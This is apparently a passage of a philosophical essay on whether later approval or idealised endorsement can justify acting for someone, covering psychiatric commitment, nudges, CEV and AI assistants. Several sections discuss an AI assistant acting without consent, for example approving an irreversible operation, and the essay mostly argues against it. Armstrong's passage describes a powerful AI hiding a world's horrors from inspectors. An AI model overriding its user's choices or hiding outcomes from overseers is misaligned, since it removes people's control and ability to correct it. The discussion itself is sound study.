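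This reply answers the objection that later consent would license brainwashing, but it depends largely on an account of the right way, which Chwang admits he doesn't supply. Children are the hardest case for him because they had no earlier opinion to compare with the one their parents, or a cult, gave them. He would need the same distinction between legitimate and illegitimate changes in values as in Bob's and Diana's cases.

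Chwang defends later consent against other objections in the same way. Van De Veer points out that lightning might kill the person before she can consent, which would make the morality of the interference a matter of chance. Chwang answers that luck can affect advance consent too, for instance if someone tricks a surgeon into believing that a patient agreed to an operation. If the surgeon's reasonable belief excuses her, a reasonable expectation of later consent should excuse the person who interferes.

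The comparison overlooks that asking for consent in advance gives Alice a chance to stop the action by refusing. If the assistant asks her only afterwards, her refusal comes too late, and she bears the consequences of its mistaken prediction. Chwang could require very strong grounds for expecting approval, but this would only make such mistakes rarer.

Chwang also considers a man who has sex with women despite their refusal because he justifiably expects them to change their attitude later. Chwang grants for the sake of argument that this is wrong, and explains the wrong by the special weight that refusal carries in sexual relations. That seems right, but there seems to be no reason why sex should be the only exception. Surgery without consent also intrudes on a person's body, and people expect to be able to refuse it up to the last moment.

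### Being glad and not minding

Someone can be grateful for an act without consenting to it, or the reverse. In one of Chwang's examples, a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, and neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. The owner can be glad that it happened and still demand payment for the ruined bag. Consent, on Chwang's account, means not minding what the other person did, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation. In his example of consent without gladness, a graduate student cited a draft of Chwang's paper and asked permission afterwards. Chwang had no wish for the student to cite it, but he didn't mind.

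The no-regret test is the wrong test for judging the prankster. The owner of the bag prefers a wet bag to a scorpion sting, so he has no regret in Harman's sense. His preference shows that the outcome was acceptable, but he can still claim compensation because the prankster had no right to touch the bag.

Later approval isn't always necessary either. Mill thought an official could seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him. Chwang explains this by the consent the man will surely give. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* gives Mill's own explanation, that the man's ignorance justifies a brief restriction. The explanations differ if the man knew about the danger and curses the official. On Mill's view, the official, who had good reason to think the man ignorant, should then let him cross. Mill's explanation seems better because it covers both why the official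 could step in and what he should do next.

### The "thank you" theory

Compulsory admission to psychiatric hospital offers a rare chance to check predictions of later approval. A common justification for it is that patients who refuse admission will change their minds after treatment and may even be grateful. The psychiatrist Alan Stone called this the "thank you" theory.

Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, interviewed 433 patients, 140 of them involuntary, within two days of admission to hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia. They interviewed 270 of the 433 (62%) again some weeks after discharge, when nobody could compel them to have treatment. They couldn't find most of the others.

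Of the 64 patients who had said on admission that they didn't need to be in hospital, 33 (52%) later said that they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 who had thought they needed it later said that they hadn't. If the changes were only due to careless answers, roughly equal numbers should have switched in each direction, so much of the shift is probably real. But some of the 64 had entered hospital voluntarily, and 61% of the involuntary patients who had denied needing admission still denied it.

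The patients' feelings about the admission hardly changed. They reported about as much coercion as before, and Gardner and colleagues found little sign that coerced patients were grateful, even when they accepted that they had needed treatment. A better mood is therefore less likely to explain the change of view, since it should have improved their other answers too.

Later studies followed only involuntary patients, or patients whom doctors detained soon after a voluntary admission. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* covers ten European countries. In England, researchers recruited patients from 22 hospitals between 2003 and 2005 and asked them a year later to rate their admission from "entirely wrong" to "entirely right".

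| Setting | When researchers asked again | Patients they reached | Share who thought admission needed or right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two US hospitals | Some weeks after discharge | 270 of 433 | 52% of those who had first denied needing it |
| Ten European countries | Three months | 1,353, about two-thirds of the sample | 63% |
| England | One year | 396 of the 778 first interviewed | 40% |

The figures don't show that approval fades with time, because the patients and the questions differed. The English result is also less certain than it looks, because the 778 patients were only half of the 1,570 eligible, and the researchers heard from about a quarter of the eligible group at the end. The share approving among all eligible patients could have been anywhere from about 10%, if everyone they missed disapproved, to about 85%, if everyone they missed approved. Neither extreme is likely, but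 patients who dislike the hospital may well avoid its researchers. The English patients who were less satisfied in their first week were also less likely to approve a year later.

Patients often judge the treatment and the compulsion separately. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* reports that two-thirds of patients at two South African hospitals recognised at discharge that they had needed admission, but only a little more than a third were pleased about it. Christina Katsakou and her colleagues describe patients who believed that hospital had prevented further harm but thought a shorter voluntary stay, or less coercive help at home, might have worked as well. *Coercion in psychiatric care* cites a study in which 51% of committed patients felt violated as a person during their care. Of the European patients, 58% of those whom staff had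 forcibly medicated approved, compared with 65% of the rest. That gap might partly reflect how ill the patients were, although it remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and diagnosis.

The "thank you" theory is right that many patients change their minds, but mostly wrong that they become grateful. These rates are also well below the near-certainty that Chwang relies on in the bridge case. A doctor who committed every objecting patient because he expected them to approve later would be wrong about a large share of them. If compulsory admission is justified, the justification must rest mainly on other grounds, such as danger or an inability to look after oneself, which the laws in Pennsylvania and Virginia both required alongside mental illness.

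Approval after successful treatment is still better evidence than approval after a forced conversion. Treatment may produce the approval by restoring the patient's ability to reason, which is what Rawls asks for. But doctors need a way to tell when she has recovered that ability. If they count agreement that she needed treatment as a sign of recovery, then every patient they judge recovered will approve, and the approval will confirm nothing. They need some other sign, such as whether she can explain the choice she faced and weigh the alternatives. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whom Gardner and colleagues quote, concludes that later approval may show that doctors were right not to give too much weight to the earlier refusal, but that it doesn't cancel that refusal.

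### Better off by which judgement

Nudges raise the same problem in a milder form. A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, for example by ticking a box in advance, while leaving every option open. Cass Sunstein, who developed the idea with Richard Thaler, holds that nudges should leave people better off "as judged by themselves", a standard he defended against criticism from the economist Robert Sugden. The phrase could refer to what people think before the nudge or what they think after it.

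Suppose a booking site adds travel insurance to Alice's order unless she unticks a box. If she has long meant to buy insurance but keeps forgetting, the ticked box helps her do what she already wanted, and she would approve of it both before and after the trip. If she thinks insurance is a waste of money, fails to notice the box and then breaks her leg on the trip, she approves only afterwards. That approval comes from the accident, so the company can't use it to claim that it respected her wishes.

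In a third case she has no view beforehand and would be content either way. Suppose 80% of customers are happy to have the insurance when the box is ticked, and 80% are happy to be without it when the box is empty. Both designs get equal approval afterwards, so the company will pick the more profitable one, even though customers favoured neither beforehand. The company could ask customers to choose, which would at least replace a guess about their approval with a decision.

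The earlier judgement doesn't always deserve priority. Someone may refuse a pension at twenty-five because retirement seems unreal to her, and understand the decision far better at sixty. But a designer who relies on the later judgement has to explain why it is better informed, not just point out that it came later. If the person's opinion changed only because she got used to the result, it doesn't support the designer's case.

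### An assistant that acts first

Suppose Alice is considering a £200 flight, and her assistant learns at two in the morning that the price will rise to £280 by breakfast. The assistant can buy a fully refundable ticket now. If there is an 80% chance that she wants the flight, buying it saves her £64 on average. If she doesn't want it, she loses the use of £200 for a few days and has to tell the assistant to cancel. Buying the ticket seems permissible, as long as the assistant tells her at once and makes cancelling easy. Her approval in the morning is useful, but the purchase was reasonable mainly because there was no time to ask and she could still refuse.

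Even here, Dworkin's principle of the least restrictive alternative favours a free hold on the fare if the airline offers one. Alice could also tell the assistant in advance that it may buy refundable tickets below a certain price. It would then have her consent, as Odysseus's crew had his, and wouldn't need to predict whether she would thank it later.

Suppose Alice is under anaesthetic for a minor operation and the surgeon finds a growth that isn't urgent. Removing it now would spare her a second operation but leave her infertile. Her assistant has her medical records and the authority to speak for her, and it predicts with 95% confidence that she would later approve. If assistants agreed to removal for a thousand patients like her, and their predictions were accurate, about fifty would be left permanently infertile by a decision they did not approve of afterward. Waiting would mean a second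 operation for those who chose removal, but it would let every patient decide for herself.

The case for operating may also be weaker than the 95% suggests. As Gilbert and Ebert's students showed, people can grow fonder of what they can't change, so some of the patients who approve may do so only because the operation can't be undone. The assistant could therefore be most confident of later approval when that approval is least informative. This matters much less for the refundable ticket, because Alice can show that she disagrees by cancelling.

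Dworkin counts irreversibility as a reason to interfere, but his examples involve stopping people from doing something permanent. When the interference itself is permanent, the same concern for a person's future choices is a reason not to interfere. An assistant could more easily justify delaying an irreversible payment that Alice ordered late at night than making one without her consent. Even a delay needs limits, or the assistant could block any decision it disliked by calling for more time.

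In an emergency, the assistant can't always wait for consent. If Alice is unconscious and will die without surgery, it should help the doctors to act, provided that she hasn't refused such treatment in advance. This is justified by her inability to decide, the need to act before she can, and whatever the assistant knows of her lasting aims. If she wakes up angry, her anger doesn't show that the doctors acted wrongly, but they should take it as a refusal of any further treatment that can wait for her decision.

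A developer who wants to learn from these cases should ask Alice separately whether she is glad of the result and whether she minds that the assistant acted without asking. If a single rating covers both, the assistant will learn from a run of lucky purchases that it doesn't need her permission.

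## Endorsement by a better-informed self

What Alice says she is glad of or minds depends on what she knows and how carefully she has thought. A developer could try to avoid this dependence by asking what she would approve of if she knew more and reasoned better. In a simpler version of the endorsement test, Alice reflects on what she wants and decides whether she endorses it, using only her current knowledge and reasoning.

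### Standing behind a desire

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are for things or actions, from second-order desires, which are about other desires. In his best-known example, an addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. If she takes the drug, she acts against the desire she identifies with. An assistant that learned only from her purchases would conclude that she values the drug and order more of it. An assistant that applied Frankfurt's distinction would stop ordering it, which seems right.

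The distinction helps less when the second-order desire is the doubtful one. Suppose a man grew up among people who taught him that loving another man is sinful, and he wishes he didn't feel such love. If second-order desires always take priority, an assistant should help him suppress that love. But he may have the wish only because of what those people taught him, and the fact that it is about another desire doesn't show that it better reflects what he values.

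In Christine Korsgaard's reflective endorsement test, a person steps back from an impulse and asks whether it gives her a reason to act as well as a desire. She answers by consulting her practical identities, the descriptions under which she values herself, such as parent, doctor or citizen. The impulse passes if she can act on it and still be someone she values being. A tired doctor can use this test to reject an impulse to ignore a patient's call.

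G. A. Cohen objected with the example of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. He has thought about the code, is proud to keep it, and endorses killing when the code requires it. Korsgaard replied that he hasn't reflected far enough, because anyone who values their own identity must also value humanity, in themselves and in others. Many philosophers doubt that this follows. Even if it does, people can sincerely endorse something after much thought and still be mistaken. Reflection also can't supply missing facts. Alice could think about her booking for a month without discovering that the assistant took a commission.

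### What an ideal self would want

Idealised accounts of value address both problems by relying on the attitudes the person would have under better conditions. Richard Brandt held that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which means repeatedly and vividly bringing all the relevant available information to mind. A fear of dogs that began with one childhood bite would probably fade this way. But vivid repetition can also weaken a desire that involves no mistake. A trainee surgeon who kept picturing every way an operation could go wrong might lose the wish to operate, even though she had learned nothing new.

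Peter Railton turns the ideal self into an adviser. For an actual person $A$, let $A^+$ be the same person with full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and no errors of reasoning. What is good for $A$ is what $A^+$ would want $A$ to want if $A^+$ were about to take $A$'s place. In Railton's example, a traveller feels ill and wants milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard for him to digest. His informed self would want him to want clear fluids. Informed and uninformed people also need different things, so a fully informed Alice would have no use for a guidebook but would want the actual Alice to buy one.

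Under David Lewis's dispositional theory, something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Valuing something means desiring to desire it, and conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Because Lewis defines value by what "we" would value, he has to allow for people who imagine something equally well and still disagree about it. A designer who wants one AI to serve everybody faces the same problem on a much larger scale.

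### Coherent extrapolated volition

Fred wants a diamond, guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, uses this case to distinguish a person's decision from his volition, which is roughly what he would want if he were better placed to choose. Yudkowsky describes the problem with giving Fred box A in four ways:

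- Fred would be disappointed when he opened it.
- He would predictably look back and wish he had chosen box B.
- He wanted the box with the diamond, and asked for box A only because of his guess.
- He would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was.

Yudkowsky proposes that the first superintelligent AI should work out humanity's volition and act on it. That volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more the people they wished they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that he is protecting others, when in fact he hates Steve and believes that hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky also imagines that people had "grown up farther together", because someone who made every decision alone in a padded cell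 would be a poor guide to what he would become among other people.

The AI would act only where the resulting wishes were predictable and largely in agreement. Yudkowsky's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends the idea only to builders who are extremely confident they can align an AI with a complicated target.

Three measures describe how an extrapolation can become unreliable. Spread is the range of different wishes it might produce. Muddle is self-contradiction, as in a person who would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't, or Bykvist's example of someone who would regret both marrying and staying single. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person. Fred would agree at once that he wants box B, so the distance there is short, but at a long distance he would find the extrapolated wish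 incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky wants distance and spread to weaken recommendations much faster than they weaken warnings. If there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, we should avoid destroying the cheesecakes we have, but we have little reason to fill our lives with cheesecake. A warning that people will predictably regret something should therefore count even when it comes from selves they can barely understand. Later in the essay, Yudkowsky drops this rule from the AI's initial design because it might make the programmers' first attempt too hard to revise. He suggests that the rule could be restored through people's extrapolated wishes.

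Yudkowsky also considers a last judge, a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it before the AI acted. The judge could catch a disastrous error, but would have to rely on present-day values. Yudkowsky points out that even most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and he is sure that something about a good future would horrify people today. The judge might see parents grieving over what had happened to their children, along with wise-sounding arguments for it. The judge's horror could mean either that the AI had failed or that morality had improved, and the judge could give only a single yes or no for the whole future. Yudkowsky leaves open whether the design would need such a judge.

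### How regret and informed approval come apart

The tests give the same result for Fred's boxes because he learns the truth as soon as he opens one. They differ on all five choices needed to define such a test.

| | No-regret test | Railton's adviser | Coherent extrapolated volition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The person affected | Her fully informed self | Humanity, as extrapolated |
| When | After the outcome | At no actual date | In a prediction made before the AI acts |
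| With what information | Whatever she has found out | Everything relevant to her situation | Whatever the AI can add to the extrapolation |
| By which values | Those she holds afterwards | Those she would have if fully informed | Those people would share after growing up farther together |
| Compared with | Any alternative she thinks of | The options actually open to her | Futures the AI could bring about |

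An outcome can pass the no-regret test but fail the test of informed approval, as in the example of Alice's half-price room. The same would happen if Fred took box A and never found out that the stone in it was glass.

Conversely, an outcome can pass the test of informed approval but fail the no-regret test. Suppose Fred gets the diamond, and then a fortune-teller tells him that stones from box B bring bad luck. He admits that he has no reason to believe her, but he can't stop thinking about it and wishes he had taken the empty box. A clear-thinking Fred with all the facts would still approve of the diamond, so neither test implies the other.

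The fortune-teller example works only if Fred's unease is mild. If it kept him awake for years, Railton's adviser might want him to have the empty box, because the adviser considers what is good for Fred as he actually is, superstitions included. Irrational regret can still hurt, and an assistant that dismissed it as a mistake would fail to count part of the outcome.

The two tests would agree if the person learned every relevant fact, reasoned well, kept the same values and compared the same options. Idealisation can settle the case of Bob, whom an AI converted to conspiracy theories, only if someone first decides whether to idealise the original Bob or the believer. Full information might bring both to the same view, particularly if the theories are false. If the AI had instead given him a taste for gambling, the original Bob and the changed Bob might still disagree when fully informed.

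### Knowing what every life is like

Full information would have to include what it is like to live different lives, and David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubt that one self could know it all. Some experiences depend on ignorance. A woman who knows every way of life can't know from the inside how it feels to live contentedly in a remote village and never wonder about anywhere else. Sobel considers an ideal self who lives each life in turn, but her memories of the earlier lives would affect how she experienced the later ones. If she forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all the memories at the end, she would still have to compare the lives from the standpoint of whoever she had become.

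Rosati adds that what people learn from an experience depends on their personality. A timid woman and a bold one could spend the same year at sea and come back with different ideas of what life there is like. An ideal self would need some personality, and any personality would leave her less able to appreciate some lives than others.

A defender can reply that most decisions require much less. To choose Alice's hotel, an adviser needs to know about the noise and the price, not what it is like to be a monk. The adviser could also learn from other people's reports that a certain life is lonely without living it. This reply is weaker for a choice such as parenthood, where Paul argues that nobody can learn the crucial facts from a description. But setting a floor on acceptable outcomes requires less than ranking whole lives. An adviser who couldn't say whether Alice would be better off as a teacher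 or a sailor could still tell her that a particular ship was unsafe.

### An ideal self as a stranger

A self with all this knowledge might have little in common with the person it advises. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its ideal world, in which light bounces between tiny machines in enormously complex patterns. It says the result is a bit like happiness and probably isn't conscious, but it can't explain it to him. Carlsmith can create either this world or one full of happy puppies, and the being tells him choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

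If Carlsmith went through the process that produced this being, he would agree with it. But he can't tell from that whether the process would help him see something valuable or replace him with somebody else. Harman's recruit faces a similar problem on a smaller scale, because he can predict that the army will make him value toughness but doesn't know whether to welcome that change.

One remedy is to limit how far the ideal self may depart from the actual one. Yudkowsky recommends a strict limit when people help one another. Someone helping Fred shouldn't extrapolate beyond what Fred would readily accept, and should defer to him if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. The limit protects Fred from people who claim to know what he really wants. It also loses some of the benefit of idealising, since the Mafioso would reject most of the advice he needs. Yudkowsky would let an AI go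 further than a friend, because he thinks humans are bad at extrapolating and too eager to interfere, and because a powerful enough AI could otherwise grant a fatal wish.

### Whether there is a reason to idealise

People trust someone with a good watch and a clear view of it to tell them the time because she is likely to be right. Enoch (2005) argues in *Why idealize?* that most defenders of idealised accounts can't give this natural reason for preferring well-placed judges, because they hold that a person's idealised attitudes make things valuable for her. On that view, there is no independent fact about value for the ideal self to get right, so it is unclear why her attitudes should count for more than the actual person's. A defender could say that idealising gives more plausible results, but then she seems to be adjusting the theory to fit values she already accepts on other grounds.

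Sobel replied that people want things as they really are. Someone who reaches for a glass of petrol, believing it is gin, doesn't want what is in the glass. Information reveals whether an object is the one she wants, which is a reason to consult her informed desires even if nothing has value independently of them. Enoch was not persuaded and restated his challenge in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

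Another reply compares value with colour. A jumper may be red only because of how it looks to people, but shoppers still take it to the window to check its colour in daylight. So even if a property depends on people's responses, their responses in some conditions can count for more than in others. The comparison leaves open which conditions are the right ones for judging a career.

Sobel's reply works well for factual mistakes, but idealised accounts usually correct much more than these. Carlsmith thinks that only one of eight examples he uses to show the appeal of idealising is a straightforward mistake about means. In that example, a man looks after an unconscious robot that he takes to be a happy puppy. In another, a man who plans to buy a grand piano would give the money to a malaria charity if he pictured more vividly the lives it would save. He already knows that the money would save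 lives, so picturing them would change only how much he cares. The reason for telling someone that her gin is petrol doesn't show that he should do what he would choose after picturing those lives.

### Different procedures and different selves

Carlsmith mainly argues that different ways of idealising a person could give her different values, and that nothing singles out one way as correct. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If her ideal self has read it, she should apparently value her own interests above all, and if not, she should stay an altruist. She would call the change brainwashing before reading the novel, but afterwards she would think the novel had opened her eyes. She can predict all this accurately and still not know whether her ideal self should have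 read it.

The order of experiences could also matter. Two versions of Alice might read the same books and have the same adventures in a different order, and end up with lasting but opposite values. Full information wouldn't necessarily reconcile them, because facts alone don't determine how to resolve a conflict between two things a person values for their own sake. A designer could add further conditions, such as empathy or calm, but would then have to explain why a calm judgement is better than a passionate one, and that explanation will rely on further values. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make the same point about attempts to correct preferences, since even deciding what counts as "full information" requires outside norms.

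Carlsmith sees several difficulties with letting Alice's own views settle which reflection procedure to use. She may be as undecided about how to reflect as she is about what to value. If she does have a view, it is unclear why it should overrule her other attitudes, and Frankfurt's account has the same problem with second-order desires. Her view could also be wrong, since some people would happily adopt a way of thinking that fixed their beliefs early and kept them permanently ignorant.

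The seemingly natural claim that such people would choose a better procedure if they were better informed uses an idealised self to decide how to idealise. Carlsmith compares this to choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. A procedure could be required to win the approval of the self it produces, but almost any procedure can do that. Someone who brainwashed Alice into caring only about paperclips could also make her grateful for the change. This version of the informed-approval test has the same weakness as the no-regret test, because the process being tested can shape the person judging it so that they approve.

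Carlsmith considers two responses to the problem. Many procedures might lead to the same values, though nobody knows whether they would. Or people could accept some vagueness, as they do about who counts as bald. He thinks that even if his possible selves didn't fully agree, few of them would want to eat as many bricks as they could.

Limited agreement of this kind could support a floor. Suppose a hundred equally reasonable procedures each produce a better-informed version of Alice, and 40 of these versions favour teaching, 35 research and 25 farming. They don't agree on a single best career for her. But if 97 of them would refuse to spend her savings on a worthless degree, the assistant has good reason to warn her against it. The agreement would be less reassuring if all the procedures shared a flaw. Carlsmith raises the possibility of an idea so seductive that every version of a person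 would adopt it on the way to full information.

He concludes that people can choose how much authority to give various imagined selves, but can't leave the whole decision to them. For an AI system, this means somebody has to choose the procedure and answer for the choice. Edelman and colleagues want systems to represent the reasons behind people's values, so that the systems can distinguish a considered change of mind from drift under pressure. That would make the choice of procedure easier to inspect, but people would still have to agree on which reasons count.

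### A terrible world that nobody can explain

An informed adviser may see that an outcome is bad but be unable to explain why in terms people can follow. Armstrong (2019), in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, asks whether a world could be terrible by human standards in a way nobody could describe to us. This seems possible at first, because people can take in only a limited range of descriptions, and even fewer that wouldn't change their values in the process. A powerful AI trying to build such a world could put everything terrible about it outside that range. Inspectors could then look at everything and still not understand it, whereas in a siren world they miss the suffering because they don't look closely enough.

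Armstrong, however, doubts that such a world is plausible. A world is terrible by human standards only if it violates something that humans value, or would value after suitable reflection. An honest adviser who knows this should be able to say roughly what it violates. For example, people could understand the summary "The machines contain millions of suffering minds" even if nobody could follow a full description of how the machines work.

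This makes it more reasonable to rely on warnings from a better-informed self, but only if the person can trust whoever passes them on. A dishonest adviser can also produce short summaries, and the person couldn't check them independently. The same reasoning suggests caution about worlds that are supposed to be wonderful when nobody can explain why. If Carlsmith's galaxy-sized self can't connect its patterns of light with anything he cares about, he has a reason not to give up the puppies for them.

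### Using reflection in real systems

Gabriel applies reflective endorsement to the principles that govern an AI rather than to its individual results. He thinks theorists should mainly look for fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite widely different moral beliefs, rather than try to discover the true morality. This avoids having to predict one ideal self's final values. For example, Alice and a neighbour of another religion might both endorse a rule that assistants must disclose commissions, and each could check the rule before anyone adopted it. They could still endorse it after one of them regretted a booking. The approach has difficulty with principles that still divide people after reflection, because their disagreement is then partly about what is fair.

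*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* tests a way to help people reflect while a system learns from them. In the first of two studies, 21 people watched a simulated farmer gather apples on a grid shared with three others, and judged whether it behaved respectfully. The procedure had four steps:

1. Each participant judged a few varied examples and explained the judgements.
2. A language model guessed which features the participant was using and suggested others to consider.
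3. The participant responded, and could go back and revise the earlier judgements.
4. The system asked about the example it was least sure of, then used the whole conversation to predict the participant's verdicts on new cases.

In the second study, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone. The researchers compared the dialogue method with a language model that received the same examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue. They also trained small neural networks on up to 30 labelled cases per person. The dialogue method used four in the first study and six in the second.

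| Method | Farming: balanced accuracy | Driving: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Same examples, no dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Separate network for each person | 59% | 79% |
| One network for everybody | 48% | 77% |

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score about 50%. The dialogue helped in both studies, though the evidence is much stronger for farming (p = 0.002) than for driving (p = 0.05). The dialogue was most useful where people disagreed. Participants used 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair used exactly the same set, so the network trained on everyone's answers did no better than chance. People agreed more about driving, where the networks with more examples did better than the dialogue.

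The farming study can't show that reflection brought anyone closer to what a better-informed self would want. Seven of the 21 participants went back to revise their judgements, and some said that the model's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. All the participants labelled the test cases after the conversation. If a suggestion had influenced someone, the dialogue system had a record of it and the comparison system did not. Part of the improvement may therefore come from predicting views that the system had helped to create. Researchers could check this by having some participants label the cases without a dialogue, and by asking everyone a month later which judgements they stood by. All the participants were also recruited from one university, and the model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

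Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that coherent extrapolated volition is "volitional all the way down" because it makes correctness depend on what humanity would want. Nobody could then check the answer without first solving the problem of extrapolation. They instead propose a fixed floor that requires an AI to pursue competence within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Developers can already test some of these requirements, for example by comparing an AI's forecasts with what happens.

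The proposals differ most clearly over well-meant lies, such as exaggerating confidence in a treatment, which can help patients keep taking it. An AI that followed the volition of idealised people would tell such lies if those people would approve, whereas Kazeev and Phan would forbid them regardless of who approved. Forbidding them is an advantage if predictions of approval are as unreliable as the evidence on psychiatric admission suggests.

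But their floor doesn't remove the need for endorsement. Kazeev and Phan measure competence by the user's goal, so an assistant could count as competent for skillfully ordering fast food for someone who would give up that goal if she thought about it. They also defend the floor as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would like to deal with. That defense appeals to reflective endorsement, but real people can examine it now, as they can Gabriel's principles.

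Anthropic's constitution for Claude takes a more modest approach, accepting forms of reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. Judging this often requires only what Yudkowsky calls a short-distance extrapolation. For example, if someone who wants a letter put into French has mentioned that she is studying for a French exam, Claude can reasonably infer, without imagining her with perfect knowledge, that she might prefer help with her own draft, and it can ask her.

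The standard is harder to apply to someone who has consulted a chatbot about every decision for a year and says, after thinking about it, that she is happy with the arrangement. Her reliance may have weakened her confidence in deciding alone, and so affected her answer. A chatbot could ask at the start which decisions she wants to keep making herself, and show her that answer when it asks again. If her answers differed, she could at least consider why.
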